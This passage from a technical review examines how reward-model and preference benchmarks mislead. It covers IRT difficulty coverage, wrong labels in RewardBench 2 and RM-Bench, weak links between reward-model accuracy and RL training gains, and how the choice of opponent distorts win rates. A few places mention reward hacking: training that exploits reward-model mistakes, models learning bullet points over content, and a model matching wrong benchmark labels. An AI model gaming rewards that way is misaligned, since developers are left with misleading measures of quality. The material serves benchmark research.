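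This is a worst-case result, and it is hard to say how often such narrow gains occur. The Rasch model, which Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, rules them out because it assumes that any rise in ability improves the chance of success on every item. Real training can break that assumption, but the size of a gap alone does not show that a benchmark has missed any progress.

### What Sun and colleagues found in 25 benchmarks

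The 25 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, agent tasks, logic, science, instruction following and medicine. None tests preferences, though IFEval comes closest by checking whether answers obey explicit instructions. Sun and colleagues ran 12 open models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, on most of the benchmarks. They used published results from 15 to 66 models for the four agent benchmarks.

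Ten benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 with an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The table shows a few of them:

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| IFEval | 541 | 0.159 | 0.046 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

Only HumanEval, a coding test, passed both thresholds. Large gaps occurred mostly in small benchmarks, while large mismatches were common in big ones. Adding items of the same kind would close the gaps but would not change the mismatch. Sun and colleagues also offer a method for writing items to fill the gaps.

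The mismatch figures are fairly precise, with standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.020. The gap figures are less precise, with standard deviations of 0.017 to 0.041, so a benchmark just above the threshold could easily belong below it. The broader finding is more reliable, because most of the largest gaps were far wider than chance would produce in an evenly spread benchmark of the same size.

To test whether mismatch matters in practice, Sun and colleagues pruned eight mathematics benchmarks toward an even spread and checked how well each one's ranking of the 12 models agreed with the ranking from the other seven. The average correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 after random pruning. Minerva-Math alone accounted for about 60% of the improvement, and three of the eight benchmarks did not improve. Correcting the mix can help a badly unbalanced benchmark, but on this evidence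 it often makes little difference to the ranking.

Sun and colleagues prefer IRT to a simple failure rate because an item's difficulty should depend on which models fail it. But when items have no chance floor and every model answers every item equally often, their Rasch model assigns the same difficulty to any two items with the same failure rate, whether strong or weak models failed them. In that case, using the Rasch model instead of failure rates changes the spacing between items but not their order.

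A two-parameter model would account for which models failed, but a standard statistical criterion favored the Rasch model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and the two-parameter fits were unreliable on the other four. This is weak evidence that items discriminate equally well, because data from a dozen models can hardly support an extra parameter for every item. Takayama and Shimizu used more than 6,500 model entries and found large differences in discrimination between items. In MMLU's high school mathematics questions, 121 of 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero.

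### Limits of IRT for language models

Human tests often have thousands of test takers, but most studies of language models test far fewer models. In simulations with up to 1,000 models, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its results but does not add another test taker. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public archive of 10.7 million answers from 444 models, though some of its datasets have results from only 11 models.

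Many of these models are also very similar, because developers build them from the same base model or train them on the same data. We learn little more about an item from ten near-copies than from one. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' answer patterns was below 0.8. This problem is especially likely in experiments on preference methods, since the models they compare often start from the same SFT model. It would be safer to estimate the items' difficulties from a broader set of models and then use those estimates to compare the new ones.

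Standard IRT also assumes that, once a model's ability is known, its success on one item doesn't help predict its success on another. A benchmark that pairs the same prompt with several versions of its answers breaks this assumption, so the formulas overestimate how much information its items provide.

A single ability may not be enough to explain the answers either. Takayama and Shimizu found that one component explained 64% of the variation in answers to high school psychology questions, but only 26% in abstract algebra. Even a dominant component can be misleading. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main factor behind many benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Preference benchmarks often combine safety, mathematics and style, so a single ability score would hide cases where a method improves one of these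 while harming another.

An item's estimated difficulty depends on which models took the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and warns that its estimates may not hold for larger ones. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) likewise limits its ability scale to the 17 models it tested as graders. Sun and colleagues refitted their difficulties after leaving out each of their 12 models in turn, and the new values correlated with the originals at 0.91 or more. This suggests that no single one of the 12 has much effect on the estimates, but it doesn't show how a much stronger model would perform. A Rasch fit gives practically the same difficulty to every item that none of the 12 solved, even if a stronger model could easily solve half of them.

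## Easy pairs and wrong labels in reward model benchmarks

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Strong models now get more than 90% of its pairs right, which leaves little room to measure further gains. Two successors, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, have harder items, but these are also harder to label correctly. A reward model that judges well loses points wherever the label is wrong.

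### How RewardBench became too easy

RewardBench has four parts. The pairs in Chat come from existing human preferences on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, another set of general prompts. Chat-Hard has pairs of answers closer in quality, and trick pairs in which the worse answer looks good but misses what the user asked. In Safety, the right answer is to refuse a harmful request or to help with a harmless one that sounds alarming. Reasoning pairs correct code or mathematics with incorrect attempts.

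Some parts are much easier than others. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges of several sizes. On Chat, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, got 93.5%, and the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 95.0%. Chat has only a few hundred pairs, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. On Chat-Hard, the same two models got 61.4% and 80.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 89.7% across all four parts, and 93.8% when its prompt included detailed instructions for judging each part.

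Land and Bikel had 108 language models judge pairs from RewardBench. All 108 chose the same answer on about 20% of the pairs. The share was 30% in Chat and 32% in Safety, but only 7% in Chat-Hard. Some of the models date from 2023, and the smallest has 0.8 billion parameters, so the pairs on which they all agreed were never much use for comparing good models.

Developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench. For the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench closely tracked scores on RewardBench 2. The relationship was weaker for other developers' models, which the team takes as a possible sign of tuning to the first version. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) still evaluates reward models on RewardBench, along with RM-Bench.

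### RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognize a better answer when the worse one looks more polished. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that it has 1,327 prompts, with 529 on mathematics, 441 on safety, 228 on code and 129 from general chat. In the chat part, GPT-4o wrote the right answers, and the wrong answers are versions of them with factual errors added. Unit tests determine which code is right, and answer keys determine which mathematics answers are right. The safety part pairs refusals with harmful answers, or helpful answers with needless refusals.

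Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one makes nine pairs per prompt. A pair is easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate answer would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

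The design produces three levels of difficulty. Land and Bikel excluded 18% of the easy pairs, 12% of the normal ones and 6% of the hard ones before their analysis, mostly because all the AI judges gave the same answer.

Reward models also reached high scores quickly on these benchmarks. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with eight billion parameters, and 93.0% for the paper's own system, OpenRS. OpenRS is an AI judge that lists the differences between two answers, writes criteria for that pair and then scores each criterion.

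### How RewardBench 2 builds its items

RewardBench took its prompts from existing tests, which developers may have used in training. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. They collected answers from 20 models, along with some written by people, and used different methods in each domain:

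| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some made on instruction | Two AI judges had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the rule |
| Math | 183 | A wrong solution | Majority vote of models, then people |
| Safety | 450 | It complies when it should refuse | An AI judge with written criteria, then people |
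| Staying on topic | 495 | It answers a slightly different prompt | People checked the method but not every item |
| Several good answers | 102 | It is false, such as a color not in the rainbow | People |

In the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues removed about 30% of the items because the second AI judge disagreed. They also found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes a model made on its own than with mistakes it was told to make. They still included both kinds because natural mistakes alone would have left too few items.

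The same Skywork reward model had the highest overall score in the 2025 results, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instruction following. Two of the six domains were already close to the ceiling when the benchmark was new. OpenRS later reached 90.7% overall.

### How much of the 20-point drop comes from the format

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of the drop may come from the format, because choosing among four answers instead of two lowers scores even if the items are no harder.

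Suppose a reward model prefers the right answer in 93% of pairs. To pick the right answer out of four, it must score that answer above each of the three wrong ones. If the three comparisons were independent, it would succeed about 80% of the time (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93), a drop of 13 points.

The three comparisons in a real item are not independent, because they share the same right answer. A reward model that rates this answer too low, perhaps because it is short, will often rate several of the wrong answers above it. Its errors then fall on fewer items, and its score drops less. If it got either all three comparisons on an item wrong or none, its score would stay at 93%. If it never got more than one wrong on the same item, it would fail 21% of the items and score 79%. The format alone can therefore lower this reward model's score by at most 14 points, so a 20-point drop would have to come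 partly from harder items.

Other benchmarks show how large the effect is in practice. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, scored reward models both on pairs and on the best of four, using the same answers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, tested their reward model on RMB, another benchmark, with two and then three candidate answers. The last column is calculated from the pairwise accuracy:

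| Test | Accuracy on pairs | Number of answers | Accuracy with more answers | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMGAP, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 4 | 49.2% | 34.3% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 80.0% | 3 | 68.2% | 64.0% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 74.5% | 3 | 62.5% | 55.5% |

Adding answers lowered accuracy by 12 to 21 points, but always by less than it would have if the errors were independent. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports a similar gap for a 7-billion-parameter judge, which scored 78.9% on RMB's pairs and 65.4% on RMB's items with more than two answers.

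On RMGAP, the three comparisons were about as hard as two independent ones, since 0.70 × 0.70 is 49%. If the same were true of RewardBench 2, a reward model with 93% accuracy on pairs would score about 86%, a loss of 7 points. A model with 83% accuracy would score about 69%, a loss of 14 points.

Malik and colleagues give both scores for 17 of the reward models they trained. Excluding three very weak ones, deliberately trained on reversed preferences, the models average 83% on RewardBench and 64% on RewardBench 2. The format could therefore explain about 14 points of this 19-point drop. For a model that starts at 93%, it probably explains less than half of a 20-point drop. These estimates are rough because errors on RewardBench 2 may overlap more or less than they do on RMGAP, and the domain with several good answers has its own scoring rule.

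The best-of-four format also enlarges gains. Suppose a new preference method raises a reward model's accuracy on pairs from 93% to 95%. With four responses, the same improvement would add about 5 points if the three comparisons were independent, and about 4 if they acted like two independent ones. A 4-point gain on RewardBench 2 may therefore be no bigger an advance than a 2-point gain on RewardBench.

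Some of the remaining drop may come from the benchmark's particular standards. Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on RewardBench 2, excluding the domain with several good answers, and it scored 68.3% without special instructions. They then had a language model write judging instructions from 100 labeled examples per domain. With those instructions, the same judge scored 86.8% on the items not used as examples. Safety rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, and precise instruction following from 45.0% to 76.1%. The judge had probably lost many of these points because it had not been told which answers the benchmark counts as correct. For example, developers disagree about when a model should refuse, and the prompt alone doesn't show which policy RewardBench 2 follows.

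Harder items have not changed the ranking much. Across the 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between scores on the two benchmarks. The correlation drops to about 0.90 without the three weak models. But the other 14 models are easier to tell apart on RewardBench 2, where their scores span 23 points instead of 13.

### A test for wrong labels

Malik and colleagues checked many of their labels with programs or AI judges, and such checks can fail. Land and Bikel's audit looked for wrong labels in RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and two other tests of preferences or AI judges, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. It also covered three factual benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K. The audit included 20,986 items and 114 models, six of which were reward models.

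The test is based on the idea that stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker models do, and with a wrong label less often. Land and Bikel turned this into a three-step calculation.

1. They removed 137 items with tied or invalid results and the 8% of items on which all the AI judges agreed.
2. They estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better.
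3. They held these abilities fixed and fitted the four-parameter curve to each of the 19,164 remaining items twice, once with an upper limit of 1 and once with an upper limit of 0.

Land and Bikel's forced-ceiling test compares how well two curves fit each item's results, one with an upper limit of 1, which can only rise as ability increases, and one with an upper limit of 0, which can only fall. The test flags the item if the falling curve fits better, and the difference in fit determines how suspicious the item is. It flagged 874 items, or about 5%.

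They could have had a computer estimate each item's upper limit and picked the items with the lowest estimates. But nearly two-thirds of the estimates were above 0.999, and some were misleading. One wrongly labeled item from RewardBench 2 got an estimate of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although the falling curve fitted its results better.

Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each one was correct, wrong or a matter of taste. They gave it each item along with arguments from up to three strong models on each side. By this standard, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels, excluding matters of taste. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had wrong or debatable labels, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. A much simpler method, which counts how many of the ten best models disagree with the label, reached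 91.5% in its own top 200. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from checking whether strong models disagree with the label, and the curve fitting adds a few points.

The test needs a range of models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

These figures depend on the judgments of language models, because the test flags a label when strong models disagree with it, and another strong model, GPT-5.4, then decides whether they were right. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that it could still share mistakes with the others. They also reviewed the most suspicious items themselves, apart from those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 had caught many real errors but sometimes judged a label correct when neither answer was clearly better.

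GPQA is a more independent check because experts wrote and validated its answers. Land and Bikel assumed that all its labels were correct, yet the test flagged six of 165 items (4%). Weaker models seem to have guessed on these items, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer. Only one of the six was among the 200 most suspicious items. Even so, a flag is a good reason to recheck a label but not enough to change it.

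### Where the wrong labels come from

The percentages in this table are calculated from Land and Bikel's item counts. The last column leaves out the items they removed before the test:

| Benchmark | Items | All AI judges agreed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,652 | 20% | 4% |
| RM-Bench | 10,324 | 11% | 7% |
| JudgeBench | 249 | 2% | 9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,385 | 1% | 10% |
| Three factual benchmarks | 6,376 | 1% | 0.5% |

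Among the four benchmarks for judges, those with fewer easy items have more suspicious labels, partly because an item that every model gets right can't be suspicious. RewardBench 2 also has three answers labeled wrong per item, any of which might be the best. But the factual benchmarks have few easy items and few suspicious labels, so hard items don't necessarily have bad labels.

The most common source of error is labeling answers by a mechanical rule. An answer can follow the rule and still serve the user worse than one that breaks it. In precise instruction following, where a program checks whether the answer obeys the rule, the test flagged 21% of the items.

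RM-Bench's hard chat pairs have the highest rate, at 32%, compared with 15% for the easy chat pairs and 13% for the normal ones. In the hard pairs, the answers labeled right are often too short to be useful. For example, when the prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the "right" answer restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the "wrong" answer is a working program. Every AI judge disagreed with the label on 27 items, of which 15 are hard chat pairs, mostly of this kind.

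These pairs are meant to test for a bias toward long, polished answers, but on many of them a good judge would prefer the longer answer. A preference method that only trained a reward model to prefer short answers would raise the model's score on these pairs and appear to have removed a bias.

Other errors come from older datasets. One GSM8K question asks how many apples two neighbors eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The official answer is 150, but the correct answer is 240, which the multiple-choice version doesn't offer. RM-Bench reuses each answer in several styles, so one mistake produces several bad items. For example, four of the 27 items that every judge "failed" come from the same miscopied fraction.

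Finally, some items have no single best answer. In one RM-Bench pair, both answers contain the same working code and differ only in the explanation around it. Such pairs do less harm in training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but in a benchmark they raise or lower scores arbitrarily.

### The reward model that agreed with wrong labels

Land and Bikel also checked which models agreed with the labels their test had flagged. Most reward models agreed with them no more often than the AI judges did. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on RewardBench 2 in 2025. It agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. The factual benchmarks showed no such difference.

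One possible explanation is accidental contamination. Skywork trained the model on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and RewardBench, RM-Bench and the others draw on similar sources, so the model could have learned some of the wrong labels directly. The other is over-optimization. When developers choose training data and model versions that do well on public benchmarks, the resulting model can reproduce the benchmarks' mistakes without ever training on their items. Skywork has not released the training data for this generation of models, so Land and Bikel couldn't tell which explanation is right. A model might also follow the same rule of thumb as a benchmark for other reasons, so they treat high agreement as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

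If the rates of 78% and 38% applied to every flagged item in RewardBench 2, the difference would add almost 4 points to the final score, which is more than Skywork's 2-point lead over the next model in the 2025 results. This doesn't prove that Skywork would have lost first place, because the rates cover all the preference benchmarks together and some flagged labels are right.

### Wrong labels as a ceiling

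If 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 96%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

Below this ceiling, wrong labels shrink ordinary gains a little. Suppose a share w of the pairs have wrong labels and a reward model judges correctly with probability q on every pair. It earns a point when it is right about a correctly labeled pair or wrong about a mislabeled one, so

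expected score = q(1 − w) + (1 − q)w = w + q(1 − 2w)

A one-point improvement in real accuracy adds 0.92 points to the score when w is 4% and 0.80 points when w is 10%.

The larger danger is that a model changes its behavior mainly on the mislabeled pairs. In this invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, 40 of them with wrong labels. A new training method makes the reward model slightly worse on the other 960 but raises its agreement with the wrong labels from 38% to 78%, the two rates in the audit:

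| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labeled pairs it gets right | 920 of 960 | 915 of 960 |
| Wrong labels it agrees with | 15 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Benchmark score | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Pairs it really judges correctly | 94.5% | 92.4% |

The score rises by 1.1 points while real accuracy falls by 2.1. A paper that reported only the score would present this as progress. The same thing could happen on a benchmark where most models score 60%, but it would take many more wrong labels to outweigh ordinary improvements. Near the ceiling, models have few correctly labeled pairs left to get right, so wrong labels account for a large share of the points they can still gain.

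RewardBench 2 may already be in this position. If all its flagged labels were wrong, and the domain with several good answers had no errors, a perfect judge would score about 91%. OpenRS scores 90.7%. A perfect judge's actual score could be a few points higher or lower, since some flagged labels are right and some unflagged ones are wrong. OpenRS may also have earned some of its score by agreeing with wrong labels, in which case its judgment is still some way from perfect. Anyone with its item-level results could check this by scoring it separately on the flagged items, as Land and Bikel did for Skywork's model.

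## Whether a higher reward model score gives a better trained model

A reward model's benchmark score is a fairly good guide to how well it will pick the best of N answers (best-of-N sampling), but a poor guide to how well it will train a language model by reinforcement learning.

### Picking the best of several answers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and general chat. Each reward model picked one answer per prompt, and the team scored the language model on those picks alone.

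Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the responses they picked. Scores in the factuality domain predicted those results best, while scores in the math domain were especially informative about results on the math and coding tests.

Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but so many of each model's 16 answers were correct that it made little difference which answer the reward model picked. Because of this ceiling effect in the test of usefulness, the correlation would probably be lower for a strong language model.

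Best-of-N sampling resembles the benchmark because both depend only on the order of the scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. Real benchmarks can still predict best-of-N results badly if they test the wrong things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-N results, and 0.09 for two rival benchmarks.

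### Training with reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. A version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Trained model's average |
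|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, barely improved the language model. Training with one that scored 49.8 produced a language model about as good as the DPO version.

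The three highest-scoring reward models came from a different lineage than the language model, but the two lineages are related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. One of these three had the same preference data and training settings as two of the Tulu-based reward models. It scored 69.4 on the benchmark, against 60.0 and 59.1 for the other two, and its best-of-16 picks were also slightly better. But the language model trained with it averaged 56.4, against 59.5 and 60.3 for those trained with the other two.

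Changing the penalty for drifting from the starting model did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model. That seems sensible, although the evidence comes from one language model and a few mismatched reward models. The team also reported the best version saved during each run, which may hide harm that some reward models do later in training.

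### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Razin and colleagues identify reward variance as another property that accuracy does not measure. Reward variance is how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers that a particular language model is likely to write. If those answers all get nearly the same score, training has little signal to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

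A simplified case shows why. Suppose a language model has one good and one bad answer to each prompt, gives each half the time, and learns every prompt separately. It computes the probabilities from a weight for each answer, and the difference between the two weights is the log-odds of giving the good one. In the simplest form of the update rule, which Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*,

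change in an answer's weight = step size × its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

If a model is equally likely to give a good answer or a bad one, and a reward model scores them 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, one step raises the good answer's weight by 0.025 and lowers the bad one's by the same amount. The log-odds rise by 0.05, which takes the chance of a good answer from 50% to 51.2%. If another reward model scores the answers 0.51 and 0.49, the log-odds rise by only 0.001. Both reward models rank every pair correctly, but training with the second takes 50 times as many steps to make the same gain.

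The table adds a third reward model, which separates the answers widely but ranks them the wrong way round on a fifth of the prompts:

| Accuracy | Difference between rewards | Good answers after 66 steps | Good answers after 3,320 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 90% | over 99% |
| 100% | 0.02 | 52% | 90% |
| 80% | 1 | 74% | 80% |

After 66 steps, training with the less accurate reward model gives much better results than training with the perfectly accurate one, which scores different responses almost the same. The perfectly accurate model gives better results only in a much longer run, and developers often stop early because long training tends to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

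Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. Multiplying every score by 50 would fix the example, but it would not help a reward model whose score range falls mostly on answers the language model never writes. The team therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

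The theory was tested on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with ArmoRM, an existing reward model, standing in for human preferences. Five reward models trained on ArmoRM's judgments agreed with it on 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but gave scores that were closer together. Although it was perfectly accurate by ArmoRM's standard, it improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

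After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated with real improvement at 0.83, while accuracy on the language model's own answers correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

Some algorithms partly correct for low variance. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, samples a group of answers and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's spread, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. This would make training equally fast with the first two reward models in the table. It cannot help when all the answers get the same score, and it magnifies any noise in the scores when the differences are tiny. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO in practice.

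### From a weak positive correlation to a negative one

In an early study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found more encouraging results for accuracy. They trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the standard of true quality and the others as imperfect substitutes. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and at 0.64 with those of PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results.

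All ten reward models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was also the language model they were used to train, so the experiment could not show the effect of lineage that Malik and colleagues found a year later. The experiment also varied only the amount of label noise, which accuracy is well suited to detect.

Later experiments with more varied reward models found a weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's improvement. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 public reward models, again using ArmoRM in place of human preferences. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was never above 0.4 on the training prompts, and it was negative on RewardBench 2's prompts. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the reward model with the lowest RewardBench 2 accuracy (39%) gave the second-largest improvement, while the one with the highest (74%) was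 in the bottom four.

The best reward model also depended on the language model. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward gave the largest improvement of all 13 for OLMo 2 1B SFT, but it made Llama 3.2 1B Instruct much worse. These results depend on how ArmoRM scores responses, since it both labeled the pairs and measured the improvement.

Shang and colleagues argue that some ranking errors do no harm. The update rule weights each answer by its probability, so a wrong score for an answer the language model almost never writes has little effect. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help when that answer is common and the best one is rare, because training could otherwise get stuck on the mediocre answer. The team adjusted accuracy to ignore some errors that are probably harmless. This usually made it a better predictor of the trained model's performance, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

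Two reward models can also choose the same answers for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two that write out their reasoning before choosing. On RewardBench 2 split into pairs, RRM-32B scored 88.5% and Qwen3-14B 87.9%. The same language model kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro checked the reasoning and judged it unsound for 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 20% of Qwen3-14B's. A language model trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points, for example, if the reward model rewards them instead of the content.

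### Restriction of range

Lai and colleagues found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between reward model accuracy and training results, far below the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues reported for best-of-16 sampling. Part of the difference may come from how widely the reward models varied in each study. On one of Lai and colleagues' three benchmarks, all the accuracies were between about 73% and 76%.

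A correlation shrinks when the things being compared become more alike, which statisticians call restriction of range. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, then

new correlation = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the original correlation and k is the share of the original standard deviation that remains. When k is 0.25, a correlation of 0.87 drops to 0.40. The same problem affects correlations reported for AI judges.

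A developer choosing between two good reward models is comparing scores within an even narrower range. Suppose benchmark scores across all reward models have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that benchmark scores and performance in use are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.87. A reward model that scores one point higher than another then has about a 53% chance of also doing better in use. A lead of ten points raises this to 80%, and a lead of 20 points to 95%.

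The 17 reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment show how much the selection matters. These correlations with RewardBench 2 scores are calculated from the published results:

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The 14 not trained on reversed preferences | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The 9 of these that match the language model | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Removing three very bad reward models, which no developer would consider using, turns a strong positive correlation between reward model scores and PPO results into an equally strong negative one. The sign changes because the highest-scoring reward models left are the mismatched ones. The narrower range of scores alone would only weaken the correlation.

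Among the 12 reward models that match the language model, including the three bad ones, scores have a correlation of 0.88 with PPO results. The nine good ones have about 31% of that group's spread in scores, so the range-restriction formula predicts a correlation of 0.50 among them. The observed correlation is −0.26, but nine models are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the gap. The language models trained with these nine finished within 1.2 points of each other, so among these nine, a better reward model seems to have made little difference.

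### What a harder benchmark improves

Good reward models' scores differ more on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which may make it a better guide to performance in best-of-16 sampling. Across the 14 reward models not trained on reversed preferences, the correlation with best-of-16 performance is 0.66 for RewardBench 2 and 0.43 for the original, but with so few models the difference could be due to chance.

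For PPO, there is no sign of an improvement. Across the same 14 reward models, the correlation is −0.72 for RewardBench 2 and −0.81 for the original, and across the nine that match the language model it is −0.26 and −0.10. Harder items can show more clearly which of two reward models ranks the benchmark's answers better, but they do not test whether a reward model suits a particular language model or distinguishes between the answers that model writes. A higher score on a harder benchmark is therefore not, by itself, good evidence of a better trained model.

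## How the choice of opponent changes a win rate

Most researchers test the trained language model itself against a fixed opponent rather than relying on reward model scores. The same two candidates can have clearly different win rates against one opponent but differ by only a few prompts against another.

### The same improvement against five opponents

Suppose a new preference method produces a model whose strength is 0.3 higher than that of a model trained with DPO. In the Bradley–Terry model, the new model then has a 57.4% chance of beating the DPO model on any prompt. Against an outside opponent, the two win rates depend on how strong that opponent is:

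| Opponent's strength compared with the DPO model | DPO model | New model | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units weaker | 98.2% | 98.7% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 2 units weaker | 88.1% | 90.9% | 2.8 | 3% |
| Equal | 50.0% | 57.4% | 7.4 | 15% |
| 2 units stronger | 11.9% | 15.4% | 3.5 | 30% |
| 4 units stronger | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.6 | 34% |

The gain in points is largest when the opponent is about as strong as the candidates, and it almost disappears when the opponent is much weaker or much stronger. Against the strongest opponent, the DPO model would win on about nine of 500 prompts and the new model on about 12. A different sample of prompts could easily reverse that order. Researchers would need about 12 times as many prompts to detect this gain as clearly as the 7.4-point gain.

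The relative gain, by contrast, grows as the opponent gets stronger. The new model's odds of winning are 35% higher than the DPO model's against any opponent, because exp(0.3) is 1.35. When wins are rare, the odds of winning are almost the same as the win rate, so the relative gain approaches 35%. An author could therefore advertise three extra wins in 500 as a 34% improvement, although the same model would show a 15% relative gain against an opponent as strong as the DPO model.

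With a weak opponent, the author could report losses instead. Against the weakest one in the table, the new model loses 26% less often.

### Very strong and very weak opponents in recent papers

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, propose MixDPO, which uses DPO on preference pairs with clearly different ratings and SFT on pairs with similar ratings. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, a far stronger model than the small ones they trained. The numbers of wins in this table are calculated from the raw win rates on the 805 prompts:

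| Training | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Mistral 7B, wins | Qwen2.5 7B, length-controlled | Qwen2.5 7B, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.39% | 10 | 0.20% | 8 |
| DPO | 5.14% | 38 | 2.38% | 29 |
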